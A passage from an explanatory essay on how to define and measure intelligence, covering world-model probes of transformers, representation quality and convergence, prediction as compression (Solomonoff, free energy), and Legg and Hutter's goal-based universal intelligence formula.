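| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

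The first two networks did very well on legal turns and well on the probe, but did poorly when the researchers changed their routes. With only 1 per cent of turns replaced, the share of valid routes fell to 69 per cent for the first network and 52 per cent for the second. Reading the right location from a network's activations therefore does not show that the network can find its way from there.

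Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each network's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route was impossible without one. The maps contain streets that run east but are labelled north-west, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. A map drawn from correct routes with random mistakes added at a similar rate was much closer to the real one.

The bad maps may not have caused the failures on detours. The impossible map shown in the main text comes from the random-walk network, which handled detours almost perfectly and still finished 74 per cent of its routes when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns. Its 50 per cent score for treating the same place alike also depends heavily on the cut-off for counting a turn as allowed. The score is 16 per cent with a cut-off of 10 per cent and 99 per cent with a cut-off of one in a million, though at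 the lower cut-off the network is poor at telling places apart. The evidence against the two shortest-route networks is much stronger.

The same tests support Li and colleagues' conclusion about the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games. It treated different move sequences that led to the same board alike 98 per cent of the time, while the version trained on championship games scored zero. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of the moves at random, 97 per cent of the random version's games stayed legal, compared with 5 per cent of the championship version's. In both Othello and Manhattan, the network trained on random behaviour had the more coherent representation. Perhaps skilled behaviour produces too few unusual situations for a network to learn how to handle them. But the random data sets were also much larger, which may explain some of the difference.

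### Predicting planets without Newton's law

A network might treat equivalent situations alike in the task it was trained on and still have learned nothing that helps with a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by giving a trained network a small amount of data from a new task and examining how it extrapolates from that data.

Their example comes from the history of astronomy. Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Newton later explained those orbits with a law of force, $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems unrelated to predicting orbits.

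The researchers trained a transformer on positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted where planets would go next almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the size of the force on a planet, and used a formula-searching program to find the law that the transformer's predictions implied. The program found a different, incorrect law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when applied to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

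This comparison is a little unfair to the transformer. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the transformer could not have inferred that mass from positions, whereas the simple predictor was given it. The researchers reduced the problem by supplying two known forces from each test orbit, enough for someone who knew the law to calculate the missing constant. They also tried pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motions do reveal the masses, and still got a wrong law.

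The failure seems real, but the network may still have represented orbits, perhaps with something like Kepler's ellipses, which predict positions accurately. It lacked a representation it could reuse to predict forces.

The researchers found a similar pattern in Othello. Networks trained on legal moves and then on something new about the board tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reproduce the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This is compatible with the good 2024 result for Othello-GPT, because that test covered only legal moves, now or later in the game. A network can use information for the task it was trained on without using it to learn something else.

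The earlier training still helped. A transformer already trained to predict moves reached 96 per cent accuracy when it was then trained to judge which colour had more discs, while one that started from scratch reached 75 per cent.

Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller version of the force test to three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, but was not told that the values were forces. Most of the predictions for the remaining points were poor. Newton's law was surely in the models' training text, so the test mainly shows that they did not recognise when to apply it.

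### The same skull, drawn in two ways

Two networks can perform equally well but have different internal representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example by comparing two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Each unit inside the network also computes a value at every position, so researchers can draw those values as a picture too.

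The first network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and a program made variations on them. Nobody had set out to produce a skull. Kumar and colleagues built the second network with the same arrangement of units, started it from random weights and used standard training to make it copy the finished skull. The two networks produce effectively identical pictures.

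In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, the two sides don't match until the final output. Changing a single weight makes the difference obvious. In the Picbreeder network, the change may make the mouth taller or one eye wink, but the result is still a skull, while in the copy it produces meaningless distortions.

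Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the matching halves of a face, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. They compare it to messy code full of copied passages. They suggest that large networks may have the same problem, which would make it harder for them to generalise and learn new things.

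One objection is that the copy may be just as orderly, but in combinations of units instead of single ones. Kumar and colleagues checked some combinations and changed many weights at once in random directions, and the difference between the two networks remained. A more serious objection is that the copy had only one picture to learn. The Picbreeder network descended from networks that had drawn other pictures, and at each stage people chose the variations they found interesting. Its neat organisation may come from that history of varied goals, and a large language model also has to do many different things. Kumar and colleagues themselves call Picbreeder a toy domain.

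Kumar and colleagues have much less evidence from language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They accept that such mistakes may disappear in larger models, but say the models' internal representations could still be fractured. That is possible, but it means that correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, so testing it requires looking inside the models.

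### Words a language model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside a much larger system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, reads activations as a list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

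Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's list at the same or a later position $t'$. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 texts to separate the model's general readiness to produce a word from the effects of one sentence. The model's output step then turns the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary.

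When researchers asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply, its answer contained only the numbers. The lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the answer. On other inputs, it showed that the model represented a bug in a piece of code or the biological function of a protein.

To test whether the model uses these representations, Gurnee and colleagues edited them, for instance by swapping how strongly two words were represented. They report that the model uses the same representations to describe what it is processing, to keep a concept active on request and to reason in several steps. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning. *Global workspace* is a neuroscience term for a limited store of information that many brain processes can read. The comparison with the model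 is partial, since a transformer has no obvious counterpart to several brain mechanisms in global workspace theory. *J-Space*, an explanation on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

A concept that many processes can read is the opposite of a fractured one, so this is some evidence that Kumar and colleagues' worry doesn't apply to everything in a large model, though it doesn't show how much of the model the worry does apply to. The lens averages over many contexts, so it selects representations that have similar effects wherever they occur, and most of the model's features are outside the set it finds. It also misses many concepts that take more than one token to name.

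### Do different networks end up alike?

If all good networks came to represent the world in the same way, the shared representation might serve as a standard for judging any one of them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, the two kinds increasingly represent the same things as similar. It proposes that both are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which it likens to Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances.

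Researchers can measure such agreement by giving photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each photograph and its caption, they list the ten other pairs with the closest activations in each model, then count how many pairs appear on both lists. With 1,000 pairs, two unrelated models would have about 1 per cent of their lists in common by chance.

Research from 2026 casts doubt on the hypothesis. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between better performance and greater similarity has been found only with this nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues also challenge the statistics in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises their argument as saying that some of the apparent agreement may reflect a growing number of possible chance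 correlations.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* objects on philosophical grounds that correlations can't settle what a state represents. Suppose a state occurs when a system sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow in the dark. The state might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "a horse or a cow in the dark" and always be right. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly because reality is not a representation and so can't be the representation that models are converging on.

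Even if the agreement is real, the networks may still differ greatly inside. The two skull networks give the same colour to every pixel, so comparing their outputs would show perfect agreement. Agreement also does not make a representation good, since networks trained on similar data may share mistakes.

### Why there is no scale for representations

The skull networks show that equal outputs can hide unequal representations, even when the outputs match for every possible input. But consider why anyone would call the copy's representation worse. Changing its weights ruins the picture, which suggests that it would be harder to adapt. The shortest-route networks have poor representations of Manhattan because they fail on detours, and the orbit network's is limited because it doesn't carry over to forces. In each case, the verdict depends on how well the system does, or would do, at something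 else. (Whether success at enough different goals guarantees a good representation is a question for theorems.)

Even if we settled which purposes matter, we would need a common scale to compare the intelligence of two systems, and researchers have not agreed on one. Probing requires a researcher to know what to look for. This is easy in Othello, where the state of the game is 64 squares, but there is no such list for everything a language model might represent. Even in simple cases, the scores can change with the probe, the way the board is described, or the cut-off for counting a move as legal.

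A network can also score well on one test and worse on another. The random-walk network tells places apart perfectly but is mediocre at recognising the same place, and the tests give no way to weigh one ability against the other. Similarity measures don't solve this problem, because they all measure how alike two representations are, not how good they are. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that the convergence claim can be made precise in various ways, and that methods for aligning representations may ignore differences of position, scale or rotation.

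Comparing machines with people is even harder, because nobody can record all of a person's brain activity or edit it one belief at a time. The test with two routes to the same corner would work on people, since it only requires answers, but it would cover only one city or one game at a time. Researchers also compare language models with recordings of brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that if the Platonic hypothesis is right and brains share the same ideal representation, the factors that bring models closer to that representation should also make them more like brains. But a scale that measured intelligence by similarity to a human brain would violate the species-neutrality requirement.

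## Intelligence as prediction

Under the prediction-based definition, a system is intelligent to the degree that it accurately predicts what it will observe. Hawkins's first definition was of this kind. Predictions are much easier to score than representations, because you can record what a system expects and compare it with what happens, without looking inside the system. Since the definition is behavioural, the transformer that predicted orbits without using Newton's law gets full credit for those predictions.

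Chen argues that we should take the definition seriously because an agent that can't foresee the effects of its actions can only act at random, and because many intelligence tests, including Raven's matrices, require people to work out what comes next in a series. An exact definition also requires a measure of predictive accuracy, and the usual one comes from the theory of data compression.

### From predictions to bits

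Suppose a predictor reads a file of 0s and 1s from left to right and, before each bit, gives a probability for each value. If it gave probability $p$ to the bit that actually came, its cost for that bit is $-\log_2 p$. Its cost for a whole file $x$ is

$$L(x) = -\sum_i \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is the next bit and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. A predictor that gives each observed bit a probability of 0.9 pays about 0.152 bits each time, so 1,000 bits cost about 152. One that always guesses at 0.5 pays exactly 1 bit each time and saves nothing. Confident mistakes are expensive, since giving only 0.1 to the bit that came costs 3.32 bits. If a predictor is always 90 per cent confident and is right nine times in ten, it therefore pays about 469 bits per 1,000.

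A predictor's total log loss, in bits, corresponds to the size of a real compressed file. *Arithmetic coding* starts with the interval from 0 to 1. At each bit, it divides the current interval in proportion to the two predicted probabilities and keeps the part assigned to the actual bit. After three bits with a probability of 0.9 each, the remaining interval has a width of $0.9^3 = 0.729$. After 1,000 such bits, the width is about $2^{-152}$. The compressed file is a binary fraction that picks out this interval, and wider intervals need fewer digits. Anyone with the same predictor can repeat the divisions and recover the original. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) gives a bound of at most two bits more than the predictor's total log loss for the length of the code.

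A good predictor therefore always gives a good compressor. Turning a compressor into a good predictor is less simple. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) did this by treating a continuation as likely if it adds little to the compressed length. When they used gzip, a common compression program, to complete half-finished pictures this way, the results were much noisier than a language model's.

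Mazor and colleagues show that this conversion can make a small error at every step, and that the errors add up. They prove that a different conversion avoids this if the compressor is *monotone*, meaning that it keeps files in the same alphabetical order after compression. Without monotonicity, even a perfect compressor may give no good predictor if *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes that they exist.

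Compressing well and predicting well are slightly different abilities. For example, a file might contain a long string of random-looking digits, followed by the short secret key that generated them. A compressor with access to the whole file can store the key and discard the digits. A predictor has to guess the digits before it reaches the key, so it can do no better than chance on them.

### The ideal predictor

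In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that does almost as well as any other on any data. It averages the predictions of every predictor that a computer program could carry out, giving more weight to shorter programs:

$$S(x) = \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\, q(x)$$

Here $q(x)$ is the probability that predictor $q$ gives to the data, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of its program in bits. Each extra bit of program halves the weight. Since the sum includes every $q$, it is at least as large as any one of its terms, so

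$$-\log_2 S(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q)$$

The total loss of Solomonoff's predictor never exceeds that of predictor $q$ by more than $\ell(q)$ bits, however long the data. If the best way to predict the weather were a 10,000-bit program, Solomonoff's predictor would have a total loss at most 10,000 bits higher than that program's, even over a century of hourly readings. This holds without anyone specifying which program is best. Delétang and colleagues connect this to compression by noting that the ideal code length for data is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

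No computer can run this predictor. Suppose a program could calculate $S$. We could then write a second program that runs it before each bit and outputs whichever bit $S$ rates less likely. $S$ gives that bit a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least 1 bit per step, or at least a million bits over a million steps. But a fixed program generates the whole sequence, and a predictor built from that program would get every bit right with zero loss. If the program is 5,000 bits long, the inequality limits the total loss of $S$ to 5,000 bits. This contradicts the million-bit minimum, so no program can calculate $S$.

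The same trick works against any predictor that a computer can run, because some program can always produce the bits to which the predictor assigns the lowest probability. So no machine can be the best at predicting everything. Solomonoff's predictor is still useful as a standard that real predictors can approximate, and Hutter made it the basis of AIXI, an ideal agent that also acts.

### What text models can compress

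Researchers were using compression to test machine intelligence long before today's language models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the idea from Mahoney's text-compression tests of 1999 to the Hutter Prize of 2006, which rewards progress in compressing Wikipedia. Language models suit such tests unusually well because their basic training minimises $L$, with tokens in place of bits. According to *Know Your Limits* (2025), gzip compresses Wikipedia text from 8 bits per byte to 2.58, and transformer-based methods compress it to 0.85.

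Delétang and colleagues tested whether this skill extends beyond text. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, raw bytes from small greyscale pieces of photographs and short clips of recorded speech. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the size of the compressor.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
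| LZMA2, a stronger general compressor | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG, made for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, made for sound | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, trained mostly on text | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla better figures, 43.4 per cent for photographs and 16.4 per cent for speech, but it compresses better than its rivals on either set of figures. The small transformer more than doubled the size of the photographs and speech because it assigned high probabilities to the wrong bytes. Chinchilla also compressed better as it read further into a sample, although its weights did not change. By this definition, a language model with fixed weights can still adapt to something new.

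The comparison looks very different if we count the size of the compressor, because Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes and each set of test data was only one gigabyte. Counting the parameters makes sense because a predictor that already contained the test data could "predict" it perfectly, just as the giant lookup table has an answer for everything. The alternative is to test on data that the predictor can't have seen. Delétang and colleagues think it unlikely, though possible, that Chinchilla's training text included some images or sounds.

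A later study, *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024), suggests that prediction training alone doesn't produce this transfer. Small transformers trained on text, images and sound beat standard compressors on new data of the kinds they had trained on, but not on other kinds. Chinchilla's success may have come from its size, the variety of its training text, or both.

### Do better compressors score higher?

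Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested the more direct claim that models which predict text better are also more capable. They collected web pages, computer code and mathematics papers recent enough to be missing from most training data. They measured how many bits per character 31 language models needed to compress these texts, then compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was almost linear, with a correlation of −0.93. A straight line fitted to the results was off by about 3 percentage points in predicting the average scores.

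The result is more impressive because the models came from many organisations and had different designs. Compression may also be harder to game than a benchmark. Three models from one series did better on the mathematics benchmarks than their compression predicted. Huang and colleagues found signs that these models had trained on some of the questions, and left them out when fitting the line for mathematics.

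Later work has complicated this result. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear relation. They then gave each model a little extra training in the answer format and tested it on more programming languages and more kinds of task. This time they found a curved relation. As compression improved, the same saving in bits went with larger and larger gains in score. The correlation with the logarithm of the score was −0.956. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. They chose the logarithm after comparing its fit with that of a straight line, so the exact shape needs confirming on other models.

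*Compression Hacking* (2025) measures a different kind of compression, in models' internal representations. Within a family of similar models, the original measure correlated with ability at between 0.83 and 1.00. Across different designs, the correlation was only 0.445, because the measure mostly followed model size. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, who measured predictions, but it shows that this argument needs a precise definition of "compression".

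All of this evidence concerns models that learned by predicting text, so it can't show whether prediction would track ability in systems built differently. Huang and colleagues also excluded models that had received further training to answer users' requests, because such models no longer predict arbitrary text well. That training makes a model more useful as an assistant, and few people would say that it makes the model less intelligent. A defender could answer that the assistant still has the ability to predict and no longer displays it, but then bits per character would no longer measure that ability.

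### Surprise and free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses the same quantity to explain living things. His *free-energy principle* starts from the fact that an organism can survive only within a narrow range of conditions. A body temperature of 37 degrees is normal for a person, while 30 degrees is very improbable and very dangerous. The *surprise* of a sensory state $s$ is $-\log p(s)$, so improbable states have high surprise. Friston proposes that organisms keep their surprise low over time. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) warns that the term "surprise" has caused much confusion, since it has nothing to do with feeling surprised.

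An organism can't calculate this quantity directly. As *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) explains, it would have to know all the hidden states of the world that cause its sensations. It can instead reduce its *free energy*, which is

$$F = -\log_2 p(s) + D\big(q(h)\,\|\,p(h \mid s)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden cause, $q(h)$ is what the organism currently believes about it, and $p(h \mid s)$ is what it ought to believe given the sensation. The *divergence* $D$ measures how far apart those beliefs are. It is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. We can also rearrange the formula as

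$$F = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log_2 q(h) - \log_2 p(s,h)\big]$$

which needs only the organism's beliefs and its model of how causes and sensations go together.

Suppose a woman hears a crash in her kitchen. Beforehand, she thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the cat was in there. A crash has a probability of 0.5 if the cat is in the kitchen and 0.05 if it isn't, so the probability of hearing one was $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.14$, which gives a surprise of 2.84 bits. She should now be 71 per cent sure that the cat is in the kitchen. If she is only 50 per cent sure, the divergence between her belief and the correct one adds about 0.15 bits, bringing her free energy to roughly 3 bits. She can remove the extra 0.15 bits by correcting her belief, but changing her belief about this crash can't remove the other 2.84. To avoid such surprises in future, she can improve her model of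 the cat's habits or shut the cat out. *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (2022) describes the same two options for any agent, which can change its model to fit the world or act.

The free-energy principle is a theory of how organisms, including bacteria and people, stay alive. It provides no criterion for which of them are intelligent. But if intelligence is prediction, the principle is the obvious way to explain why an intelligent system acts at all. This explanation has led to a well-known objection.

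### The dark room

If organisms act to minimise surprise, it is unclear why they don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out that an agent could minimise its prediction error by sitting still in the dark. Its almost perfect predictions would not make it intelligent.

Friston's supporters can reply that $p(s)$ already reflects what the organism needs. People are rarely starving, so a person who stays in the room will soon have some very improbable sensations. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) generalises this by building an agent's preferences into the states it expects, so that the agent lowers its surprise by getting what it prefers. This solves the problem, but the same paper observes that any scheme for optimising anything can be put in these terms. Someone who "expects" to be rich, and works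 until he is, has reached a goal without showing any skill at forecasting. If preferences count as predictions, the prediction-based definition becomes the same as the goal-based one.

Another reply is to make the agent curious. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) gives its artificial agent a "wandering phase", in which it prefers actions that should improve its model of the environment. This gets the agent out of the room. However, the designers added this preference, and during this phase the agent looks for situations it can't yet predict.

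A better reply is that the objection applies to a theory of motivation, not to the definition. The definition is about how well a system can predict and doesn't require it to look for easy things to predict. A student who takes only easy exams gets high marks, but we can find out how good she is by giving her the same exam as everyone else. Huang and colleagues similarly gave every model the same texts. An agent that has spent its life in a dark room would do very badly on such a test.

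### The forecaster who never acts

Chen raises a different problem with the plain definition. If two people predict rain equally well but only one takes an umbrella, the definition counts them as equally intelligent. It also counts a weather-forecasting system as intelligent. Chen concludes that the definition leaves out the link between knowing what will happen and acting sensibly on it.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, sees intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future, according to Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025). His book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) extends prediction to life itself. According to MIT's Poggio Lab, he thinks intelligence is continuous from the first self-replicating molecules to modern AI, and that language models are truly intelligent. On this view, a bacterium that keeps swimming forward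 when food concentration is rising has a little intelligence, because it behaves as if there will be more food ahead.

His evidence about life includes an experiment with random strings of computer code, in a language with only eight instructions. After a few million interactions, programs that copied themselves appeared and grew more complex. This is good evidence that self-reproduction can arise from disorder, but much weaker evidence about intelligence, because a program can copy itself without predicting anything. The definition also needs to restrict "influence", since a volcano greatly influences the future. Presumably the influence has to depend on the prediction and be directed at some outcome, which again brings in goals.

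Chen's *Extended Predictive Hypothesis* defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and "to benefit from that prediction". The benefit has to come from the prediction rather than from luck, but it can go to someone else, as when a parent works hard for the family. Chen calls the ability to benefit from predictions *gainability* and divides it into thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. The first part brings creativity into the definition, because someone who thinks of ten solutions to a problem is more likely to find an elegant one than someone who thinks of two.

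Chen also distinguishes *spontaneous* prediction, such as planning a route through a city, from *reactive* prediction, such as seeing that a pen is about to roll off a table. Chen considers today's AI mostly reactive, but that is doubtful for language models that write out a plan, test it and change it.

The extension closes the gap, but it handles two of the hard cases badly. A paralysed person may predict the rain, think of taking an umbrella and know that this would be best, yet be unable to benefit. Chen describes gainability sometimes as thinking of actions and judging them, and sometimes as achieving good outcomes. The paralysed person keeps his intelligence only under the first description. Someone who is given a fortune would become more intelligent, because Chen counts the actions that a person sees as achievable in her circumstances, and money adds many of those. Chen also says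 that someone who predicts poorly but thinks of many actions can be highly intelligent, which makes it unclear how much prediction still matters.

The person without an umbrella may enjoy getting wet or may have been careless that morning, and neither shows that he has less ability. The weather-forecasting system seems unintelligent mainly because it can predict only the weather. Most people would probably call a forecaster very intelligent if it could accurately predict what would follow from any action you described, even if it never acted itself.

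This requires more than predicting what will happen next. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but forcing the needle back up won't prevent the storm. A system that has only learned which events follow which may not distinguish signs from causes. The definition therefore works better if it covers predictions about actions that nobody has taken. Chen is still right that someone has to think of the actions, because there are usually far too many to ask the forecaster about each one.

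### Which predictions count

The measure $L$ weights every bit of an observation equally, although most details of the world aren't worth predicting. Suppose a car's camera records a tree-lined street. Predictor A saves 1,000 bits per second by anticipating how the leaves will move, but assigns a probability of only 50 per cent to what a child at the kerb does next. Predictor B can't predict the leaves at all, but assigns 99 per cent to what the child does, which saves just under 1 bit relative to A. A is about a thousand times better when measured by compression, even though B would be the better choice to drive the car.

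Results from language models show a milder version of the problem. The relation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or general knowledge with compression of code. For mathematics problems that models solved by writing programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers worked better than either alone. The researchers had to know which ability they wanted to measure before they could choose the right text.

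Solomonoff's weights don't help here, because they favour simple predictors but still count an error about a leaf as much as an error about a child. Testing a system on a very wide range of data has the same problem as judging representations over many purposes, since someone has to decide how much video, text or birdsong to include. Chen notes that people choose what to predict, whereas designers choose what AI systems predict. An intelligent driver ignores the leaves, and a measure can credit her for this only if it takes into account her goal of driving safely.

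## Intelligence as achieving goals

A driver who ignores the leaves and watches the child is good at driving safely, so we might define intelligence by success at the goal instead of by prediction. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), John McCarthy defines it this way, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He adds that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence, in varying kinds and degrees.

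The words "computational part" exclude physical ability from the definition. A strong swimmer can cross a river that a weak swimmer can't, but if they are equally good at working out how to cross it, they are equally intelligent under this definition. Paralysis also doesn't make a person less intelligent under it, because only the muscular part of the ability is lost.

McCarthy also treats intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, some of which researchers understand, so his view is not purely behavioural. He admits that nobody can yet say in general which kinds of computation should be called intelligent. The chess programs he discusses played at grandmaster level with fewer of these mechanisms than a human player has, "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". A program and a grandmaster could therefore win equally often without being equally intelligent.

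### When a system has a goal

McCarthy's definition does not explain what a goal is. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* points out that defining a goal as whatever a goal-directed system pushes towards is circular unless we can already recognise such systems.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward), addressed the problem in a 2016 essay. According to Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*, he borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that having a goal depends on the relation between a system and an observer. In Sutton's account, a system seeks a goal if it is more useful to understand the system in terms of its outcomes than its mechanisms.

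Whether a thermostat passes this test depends on who is observing it. A resident does best to think of it as trying to keep the house at 20 degrees, but a technician repairing it needs to think about switches and wires.

Facts about a system determine whether it is useful to describe it as having goals, so goals are not just a matter of opinion. A resident who treats the heating system as having the goal of keeping the house warm can predict that it will come on if somebody opens a window in January. Supposing that a stone wants to lie in the garden doesn't help anyone predict anything new about it. Even a programmer who knows every line of a chess program will usually predict its moves by asking which ones are good, because tracing the code by hand would take far too long.

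A thermostat can have a goal and still have almost no intelligence, because the computational part of its success is one comparison between two temperatures. In an interview on AIhub, Sutton repeats McCarthy's definition and says the modern way to state a goal is in terms of reward. Reward is a number, so it allows a mathematical definition.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their own summary, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. They define the *universal intelligence* of an agent as

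$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent's policy, which can take into account everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, the agent guesses the number of heads, and it keeps the coins if it is right.
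- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, measured on a chosen *reference computer*. As in Solomonoff's predictor, each extra bit halves the weight.

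The goal has no symbol of its own because it is part of the environment. A chess environment rewards winning, and a maze rewards getting out. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal with treats, which works even though nobody can explain the task to the animal.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as part of intelligence. If an examiner asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 next, which no examiner would accept. Giving more weight to simple environments rewards agents that choose the simpler explanation.

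Intelligence leads to success only on average. Suppose a man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" You soon learn that he hands over the note whenever you answer yes. You don't know that he will shoot you if you answer yes to the thirteenth. The intelligent answer is still yes, while someone less intelligent might miss the pattern, say no and live. Legg and Hutter use this case to show why intelligence can't be defined as success in a single environment.

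Their formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, and remembering its previous action raises its score further, because it can then learn to alternate between actions. Both versions fail on a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward now, while climbing gives nothing now and a much larger reward a turn later. An agent that looks two steps ahead can handle the slide. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores below even the first table-keeping agent, because it can only play chess.

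The giant lookup table gets full credit for whatever it achieves. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an enormous table. A language model with fixed weights also gets credit for adapting during a conversation, because a policy can respond to the whole history without changing.

### Two agents in three environments

A small example shows how the weights work. Suppose that there are only three environments and two agents, A and B.

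| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 0.9 |

The scores are

$$\Upsilon(A) = \tfrac{1}{4}(1) + \tfrac{1}{32}(0.2) + \tfrac{1}{1024}(0) \approx 0.256$$

$$\Upsilon(B) = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.6) + \tfrac{1}{32}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{1024}(0.9) \approx 0.179$$

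A wins, although B does far better in two of the three environments. B's excellent result in environment 3 adds less than 0.001 to its score.

The complexities depend on the reference computer, much as the length of a program depends on the language you write it in. Another computer might have a short built-in command for something in environment 2 but none for environment 1. Suppose this swaps their complexities, so that environment 1 takes 5 bits and environment 2 takes 2. A's score falls to 0.081 and B's rises to 0.245. B is now three times as intelligent as A by this measure, although neither agent has changed.

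According to the invariance theorem, changing computers alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, $c$, because any general-purpose computer can run another's programs if it first loads a translator. For a million-bit file, a 100-bit translator makes little difference. But Legg and Hutter's formula uses complexity as an exponent, so a change of 3 bits can multiply or divide a weight by 8. Since A's score might fall by a factor of $2^c$ while B's rises by the same factor, A is guaranteed to stay ahead only if its score is more than $2^{2c}$ times B's. That means 64 times for 3 bits, and about $10^{60}$ times for 100. No agent could have such a lead in practice, because some very simple environments reward every agent whatever it does.

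### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent with the highest possible universal intelligence is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines Solomonoff's ideal predictor with a rule for choosing actions:

1. Begin by giving every environment the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.
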